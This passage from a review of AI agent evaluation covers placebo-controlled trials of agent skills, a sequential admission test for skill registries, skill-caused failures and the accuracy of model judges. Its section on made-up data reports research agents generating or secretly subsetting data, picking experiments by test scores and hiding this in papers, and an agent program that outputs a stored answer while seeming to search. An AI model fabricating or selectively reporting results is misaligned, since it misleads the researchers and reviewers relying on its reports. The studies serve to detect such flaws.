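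A skill's content matters most when the model does not already know it. *SkillCenter* (2026), which presents a large skill library, reports an experiment in which skills chosen by keyword search never beat irrelevant skills of the same length. Giving the agent the one skill it needed had a decisive effect, but only on tasks that depended on conventions the agent could not have known.

### A skill based on Popper's philosophy

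Some skills instruct a model to reason like a scientist. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) tested one based on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science progresses through attempts to refute its theories. The skill instructs the model to treat each program as a conjecture and to run the most severe tests it can devise.

İşcan registered the hypotheses before collecting the data and compared four arms on a set of Python problems: no skill, the full skill, the skill's Popperian headings without the procedure beneath them, and a placebo of the same length that gave general programming advice. A script ran each program to check whether it worked.

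| Arm | Claude Sonnet 4.6: passed on its only attempt | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B: passed at least once in eight attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No skill | 95.1% | 34.8% |
| Headings only | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| General programming advice | 96.9% | 54.3% |
| Full skill | 95.7% | 56.7% |

Sonnet solved nearly all the problems unaided, so no skill could have helped it much. The very small Qwen model gained 22 points from the full skill, but it gained the same from the headings alone and nearly as much from general advice, so the 22 points alone are not strong evidence for Popper's method. The interval for the full skill's lead over general advice runs from −4.3 to 9.2 points, so the skill's content could still have a modest benefit. For Qwen, a problem also counted as solved if any of eight attempts passed, whereas a user normally gets one answer.

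The study also shows how such a skill can gain a good reputation. In a pilot with seven problems, the full skill beat no skill by 14 points, but on 163 problems it led by 0.6 points. A model that judged the answers for substance gave 10 points out of 20 to a text with Popperian labels and no code. Real answers from a similar version of the skill averaged 14.

### A placebo that worked

A placebo on the same subject as the skill may improve the work by itself. Chettupalli and Dingari tested a published skill for AP style, the Associated Press's rules for news writing. Their placebo gave general advice on reporting, verification and corrections, but included none of the rules the grader checked.

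With the placebo, Claude Haiku 5.5 still followed some of those rules. It wrote "over" instead of "more than", as the grader required, in 12 of 31 news briefs, and it wrote sums of money in AP form in 10 of 26. It did neither without the placebo. Chettupalli and Dingari suspect that the placebo's talk of newsrooms led the model to apply conventions it had already learned.

The real skill had a much larger effect. Haiku passed 11 of 13 exercises with it and 9 of 44 with the placebo. Chettupalli and Dingari conclude that a placebo meant to have no effect should come from an unrelated activity. A placebo from the same activity tests whether the skill's specific rules add anything to general advice.

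### An admission test for skills

They ran these comparisons to try out an admission test for registries, the public catalogues that decide which skills to list. The test works like an exam:

1. The registry records a digital fingerprint of the skill, so that the author cannot change it later.
2. The examiner commits to the exam's rules and to a secret number. A public service then publishes a random number, and the two numbers together generate the tasks. Neither the author nor the examiner can tailor the skill or the exam to the other.
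3. The agent attempts each task with and without the skill at the same time.
4. A script updates a running score after each task. The exam ends when the score is high enough to admit the skill, when the skill is very unlikely to add at least five points, or after a fixed number of tasks.

The running score is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the skill helps. When the tasks are pass-or-fail, the script multiplies this wealth by

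- 1 + λ/2 if the agent passes only with the skill;
- 1 − λ/2 if the agent passes only without it;
- 1 if both attempts have the same result.

The stake λ can change from task to task, but the script must set it before the result is available. With λ fixed at 0.5, for example, 14 straight wins raise the wealth from 1 to about 23. If the skill is useless, wins and losses are equally likely, so the expected wealth stays at 1 and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. That limit applies to a registry that admits skills at 20, even if it checks after every task and stops at the best moment. In simulations, an ordinary significance test repeated after every task admitted between 20% and 34.5% of useless skills.

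An author could still submit a useless skill repeatedly. When every exam used the same threshold, such a skill was admitted within 20 attempts 42.4% of the time. The registry therefore divides its 5% error allowance among the attempts. The first gets 2.2%, the second 0.7%, the third 0.4% and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts the author makes. The wealth needed for admission rises from about 46 to 139 to 265. Dividing the allowance this way cut the admission rate over 20 attempts to 2.4%. The protection fails if an author returns under a new name and the registry does not recognize them.

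A skill's admission is evidence only that its text raised this agent's pass rate on this kind of task. The measured gain is an unreliable estimate of the true gain because exams tend to stop when the results look good. In simulations, the measured gain averaged more than 8 points when the true gain was 5.

The test also does not show why a text helped. It correctly admitted the AP placebo, which did raise the pass rate. In another exam, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL's pass rate rose by 5.7 points with a skill that Chettupalli and Dingari had filled with false mathematical shortcuts, though the gain was too small for admission within 600 tasks. Nemotron hit its length limit in 35% of answers without the skill and only 1% with it. In the same study, none of three published mathematics skills helped either of the two models.

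### Failures that skills cause

A skill that helps on average can still make an agent fail a task it would otherwise pass. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, looked for such failures on tasks from SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 with the original skills and with public skills that had similar descriptions. They compared each failed run with a successful run on the same task that used a different skill or none. After removing duplicates and unclear cases, they attributed 125 failures to skills.

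| Failure | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent did a required part wrongly | 46 | It gave net exports as a fraction of GDP, although the task asked for a percentage |
| The agent left out a required part | 36 | It made the settings in the skill's example adjustable, but not the model settings that the task also listed |
| The agent did not finish | 4 | It spent its budget on exploration, setup and checks |
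| The agent put its output in the wrong place | 24 | It used the folder that looked usual for the project instead of the one in the task |
| The software environment did not match | 13 | It tested its work with a newly installed library that the grader did not use |
| The skill was off-topic | 2 | It skipped required files because the skill was for a different kind of project |

The first three rows cover 86 faults in carrying out the task. In many of them, the agent treated an example or default in a relevant skill as a requirement. Clearer guidance on when to use a skill would have prevented few of these failures, although more than half of public skill files lack it.

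The attribution to skills is less certain than it appears in the table, because each comparison sets one run against another. If an agent passes 60% of the time with either of two skills, the first run will fail and the second will pass in 24% of pairs by chance. For this reason, Zhang (2026) warns in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* that counting such reversals does not measure the share of tasks that a skill harms. Dong and colleagues tried to exclude chance differences by reading the trajectories and discarding cases with too little evidence. But in 87 of the 125 cases, the successful run used another skill, so these cases do not show that the agent would have done better without a skill.

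They also found 182 cases in which the agent passed with a skill but used more tokens and more time than in the comparison run, and at least one of the two more than doubled. In the largest group, 67 cases, the agent tested and checked excessively after completing the main work. Grounding skills consist largely of checks, so a trial of one needs to record the tokens and time those checks use.

### The minimum trial for a grounding skill

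None of the comparisons above counted invented references or unsupported claims. A trial of a grounding skill, such as the citation audit described earlier, would have to count both under conditions that rule out the other explanations.

Agents should answer the same questions under at least three conditions: no skill, a placebo and the full skill. The most useful placebo is general advice on using sources carefully, the same length as the skill but without its specific steps. If this advice works as well as the skill, the steps add nothing. A second placebo on an unrelated subject would show how much of any gain comes from length and layout. Every prompt should state the rules that the graders apply, and someone other than the skill's author should choose the questions.

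The trial also needs far more than three or five runs per arm. Suppose 30% of reports written without the skill contain an invented reference, and 15% of those written with it do. The trial would need about 120 reports in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Reports on the same question tend to share faults, so 120 questions answered once are more informative than 12 questions answered ten times.

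The analysis should include every run, even those in which the agent never opened the skill. Zhang points out that when we compare runs that used a skill with runs that skipped it, the agent has chosen which runs are in each group. If agents tend to open the skill for harder questions, for example, a useful skill could look harmful.

The main outcome should be the failure that the skill is meant to prevent. For a citation audit, that is the number of invented references and unsupported claims in each report, not a pass rate or a general quality score. The people or models that count these errors should not know which arm a report came from. Researchers should first remove audit tables and other traces of the skill, because İşcan's judge rewarded labels that nothing supported.

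As with evidence gates, the researchers also need to measure how much useful work is lost when agents use the skill. They should report how many supported claims each arm produced, how many questions it answered and how many reports it finished. Counting only errors would have missed the loss of right answers in the SimpleQA test described earlier.

A skill comparison should also report tokens and time. If the skill makes the agent work much longer, the comparison should include another arm where the agent gets the same extra budget without the skill. Zhang's review cites a study of web agents in which the gains from added guidance could disappear once the agent without guidance was allowed more steps.

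## How well judges detect ungrounded work

The measured effect of a grounding skill depends on how accurately the judge counts errors. Suppose reports written without the skill contain 40 unsupported claims and reports written with it contain 20. A judge that catches half of these claims and raises 15 false alarms in each group would count 35 and 25, so the skill would seem to remove less than a third of the errors instead of half. Most of the failure counts in the earlier sections came from models or scripts and have the same weakness.

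### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually test a judge on items that experts have already labelled. The simplest score is the percentage of items on which judge and expert agree, but a useless judge can score well if one label is much more common than the other. In this invented example, an expert and a judge label the same 100 claims.

| | Expert: unsupported | Expert: supported | Total |
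| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: unsupported | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Judge: supported | 8 | 74 | 82 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 86 claims, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.86. If both had handed out their labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on many. This chance agreement is

p_e = 0.18 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.692.

Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the judge achieves:

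κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e) = (0.86 − 0.692) ÷ (1 − 0.692) ≈ 0.55.

A judge that called every claim supported would agree with the expert 80% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

Kappa does not distinguish missed errors from false alarms, so studies also report recall and precision. Recall is the share of claims marked unsupported by the expert that the judge also flags (12 of 20, or 60%). Precision is the share of the judge's flags that the expert confirms (12 of 18, or 67%).

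### The judge in the AutoResearch study

Fei and colleagues compared two judges on the 50 trajectories that three experts had labelled. One was a single call to Claude Opus 5, which received only the transcript. The other was the agent that labelled all 800 trajectories, and it could open the code, logs, data and report.

| | Single call, transcript only | Agent with access to files |
| --- | --- | --- |
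| Kappa for the 45 failure patterns | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Kappa for the four root causes | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Recall for patterns | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Precision for patterns | 70.2% | 85.4% |

The agent still missed about one in five of the failures the experts had recorded, and about one in seven of its findings did not match the experts'.

Fei and colleagues conclude that a judge needs the files. This is plausible, but the agent also had a detailed rubric, nine rules against common misjudgements and a script that made it redo thin analyses. Some of the improvement may come from these.

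The experts' agreement with each other, 0.85, is a natural upper limit for the judge's agreement with them. They reached it after five rounds of refining the definitions together, so a newcomer with only the written definitions would probably agree with them less. The judge's rules also came from earlier rounds of annotation, which may have raised its score.

The pattern counts are another reason for caution. The judge's accuracy (92.1%), precision and recall imply that, in the sample of 50 trajectories, the experts found about 11 patterns per trajectory and the judge about 10. Across all 800 trajectories, the judge averaged 16. The sample was stratified, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The judge may have flagged patterns more readily in the full study, in which case its agreement with experts there could be below 0.75.

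Labels are least reliable for failures of cognitive depth. A code file that contradicts the report is conclusive evidence, but a judge who labels an agent as stuck in one framing has to decide what else the agent should have considered. The most common pattern overall, finding a flaw and not acting on it, is also a failure of cognitive depth. Its label is probably one of the more reliable in this group, because the judge can see that the agent wrote the flaw down and didn't change its conclusion.

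### Made-up data and favourable results

In May 2026, *Science* reported that Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University had told a conference that two research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, made up data and engaged in "p-hacking", running an experiment many times and reporting only the best outcome (opening of the article reposted by Library Learning Space, 2026). According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, this misconduct took "a lot of sleuthing to track down".

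In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) invented a task that no model could have seen in training, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. A legitimate method should then score no more than about 80% or 70% respectively, so a clearly higher score is a warning sign.

Each system carried out 20 projects. The AI Scientist-v2 used only part of the supplied data or generated its own in five projects, and its papers disclosed this only some of the time. In three of the five, it reported 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory used partial or generated data in two projects, and neither paper mentioned it. A score on generated data is a fabricated result if the paper presents it as a score on the supplied data, while a score on an undisclosed subset is real but does not support the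 paper's claim.

To test for selective reporting, Luo and colleagues examined the step in which each system scores its own experiments and picks the best. They took five experiments from each of 20 projects, choosing them so that the best one in training and validation was also the best on the test data. Then they reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that ignored the test scores, as it should, would have kept choosing the same experiments.

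| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory: original scores | Agent Laboratory: reversed | AI Scientist-v2: original scores | AI Scientist-v2: reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems favoured attempts with high test scores, and The AI Scientist-v2 did so far more strongly. When a system makes many attempts, some do well on the test data by luck, and these systems tend to report those.

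Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately chose flattering metrics, so the findings are milder than "misconduct" suggests. Agent Laboratory's choice of metric depended mostly on which one the prompt listed first. The models date from 2025, so the rates may have changed. But a newer model in the same harness would still have access to the test scores, so hiding them is a more dependable remedy than upgrading the model.

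### What the manuscript leaves out

Luo and colleagues also measured how well a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can detect such flaws when acting as a reviewer. For each of four flaws, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. It saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Flaw | Caught: paper alone | Caught: with logs and code | False alarms: paper alone | False alarms: with logs and code |
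| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Test data leaked into training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Results selected afterwards | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Average | 47.0% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

The reviewer was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, about the same as chance, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code.

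The contrast comes partly from the study's design. Leaks and misused metrics were rare in the real projects, so the team inserted some by hand. For leaks, they altered the code and logs, so someone reading only the paper had little or nothing to find. False alarms also matter more in practice than in this balanced test. If one project in ten had a given flaw, fewer than a quarter of the better-informed reviewer's flags would be correct.

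A manuscript is the agent's description of a run. An agent could write "Our method reached 100% accuracy on the test set" whether it used the supplied data, an easy part of it or data it had just generated, and whether it tried one method or fifty. A reader can tell these cases apart only by checking the files.

Even reading the code is sometimes not enough to detect ungrounded work. In one AutoResearch task, an agent had to search for the arrangement that best suppresses errors in a quantum computer. Its program contained a real search, but the search ran only if a setting was switched on. The setting was off by default, so the program wrote out a stored answer instead. That answer probably came from a real search in an earlier session, but the submitted program did not compute it. A reviewer who found the search in the code could easily conclude that everything was in order. To notice the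 problem, the reviewer has to trace which part of the program runs.

Running the code is a stronger check than reading it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week study in which 936 agents wrote papers and reviewed each other's work. Maier concludes that agents are reliable checkers when they run the code. In the first of the study's 35 laboratories, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Most of the experiments used small language models, so a checker could rerun them. This check is much harder when a rerun takes weeks or needs a physical laboratory.

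### A script, a model and people on the same numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had several judges examine the same reported numbers. Of the numbers that annotators labelled by hand, 211 were real results. The annotators traced 158 of these to the right source and found the other 53 unsupported. This table uses their labels as the standard.

| Judge | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted | Typical mistake |
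| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Script that looks for the number anywhere | 158 of 158 | 50 of 53 | Accepts any number that appears in the files |
| Script that also compares the context | 78 of 158 | 7 of 53 | Misses true numbers, often because a different entry in the files scores higher |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 19 of 53 | Accepts a real number from the wrong experiment or measure |

One paper reported that "half-chain entropy" rose to 0.8749 bits. The second script used that wording to match the number to an entry named half_chain_entropy_bits, which had the value 0.87487. The script then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers and certifies the reported number only if it scores higher than all of them. Without this test, it would have certified 18.9% of deliberately wrong numbers instead of 1.3%.

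Claude Opus 5.5 was given the sentence and the three best-matching entries. It accepted far more of the traceable numbers than the second script did, but also more of the unsupported ones. All 19 unsupported numbers it accepted were real but attached to the wrong result. The two judges work well together. Among the numbers not used for tuning, both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest using the script to certify what it can and the model to sort the rest for human review.

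The human labels are not perfect either. Agreement between two annotators on 48 numbers rose from a kappa of 0.75 to 0.89 after one of them revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the same annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the first labels, 15 labels stayed the same and the other five all changed to "wrong source". This suggests that people also tend to overlook misattributed numbers at first.

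### Experts who check claims against the literature

Prose claims are harder to check than numbers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims from deep research reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four out of five of these were false. The team made the false claims by altering real sentences, for example by inventing a reference, reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification.

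Working alone, the experts got only 60.8% of the hidden tests right. Even if they misjudged every true claim, they must also have misjudged about a quarter of the false ones. They knew about the hidden tests, and part of their pay depended on passing them, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the errors. Checking one such claim can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds of them.

The experts did much better as auditors. When an agent disagreed with the existing label, it submitted its own verdict with evidence, and the expert decided which side had the better case. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, the experts' accuracy on the hidden tests was 90.9%. Some of the gain may come from looking at the same claims again. The procedure also can't catch mistakes that the agent and the expert share, because the agent raises no dispute.

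Huang and colleagues check claims against documents beyond the cited source, since many claims have no citation and a source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Their verifier reads the whole report, searches for relevant documents, looks in each one for answers to detailed questions, and searches again if the evidence is weak. On their benchmark, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an older method that compares claims with search snippets. The comparison somewhat favours their verifier, because similar agents helped to revise the benchmark's labels.

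A literature search and a citation check can give opposite results for the same sentence. In the hospital example, other trials might show that text reminders reduce missed appointments, even though Harlow 2021 does not. Researchers counting unsupported claims need the citation check, while a manager deciding whether to buy a reminder system needs the literature search.

### Judges that grade their own family

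Many judges come from the same company as some of the agents they grade. For example, GPT-6 Astra graded the papers in the study by Lee and colleagues, including its own, which scored highest. A high overall kappa does not rule out favouritism, because a judge can agree with experts on most agents and still be lenient towards one.

When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of those papers, it failed fewer integrity items in every group.

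| Developer of the agent | Items failed by GPT-6 Astra | Items failed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Thirty papers are too few to show whether Claude favours Anthropic's agents. Claude was most lenient towards them in percentage points, but the differences between the groups could be chance (p = 0.26), and Claude reduced OpenAI's failures by a larger proportion than Anthropic's. The judges also ran in different harnesses.

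The two judges agreed on 81.2% of the integrity items, but kappa was only 0.38 because most items pass. Each judge's decisions also varied between gradings. When Lee and colleagues had both judges grade 52 papers four times each, GPT-6 Astra reached the same decision on integrity all four times for 86.5% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 69.2%. A paper must pass all of its roughly 18 integrity items, so one changed answer can reverse the result. Claude graded 26 of the 30 papers only once, so this variation may partly explain why it passed 12 papers and GPT-6 Astra passed 6.

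Lee and colleagues also compared GPT-6 Astra's verdicts with the scientists' opinions. The scientists read anonymous papers by three agents, and the team split the scientists' comments into individual criticisms.

| Question to the scientists | Criticisms | Covered by the marking scheme | Judge agreed, where covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the paper achieve the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
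| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94.0% | 83.2% |
| Does it match the original paper's quality and impact? | 73 | 75.3% | 63.6% |

The perfect score in the first row measures only recall, the share of faults found by the scientists that the judge also found. A judge that failed every paper on every item would also score 100%, so the score gives no information about false alarms. The comparison does not test the integrity verdicts either, because the scientists did not compare the papers with their logs.
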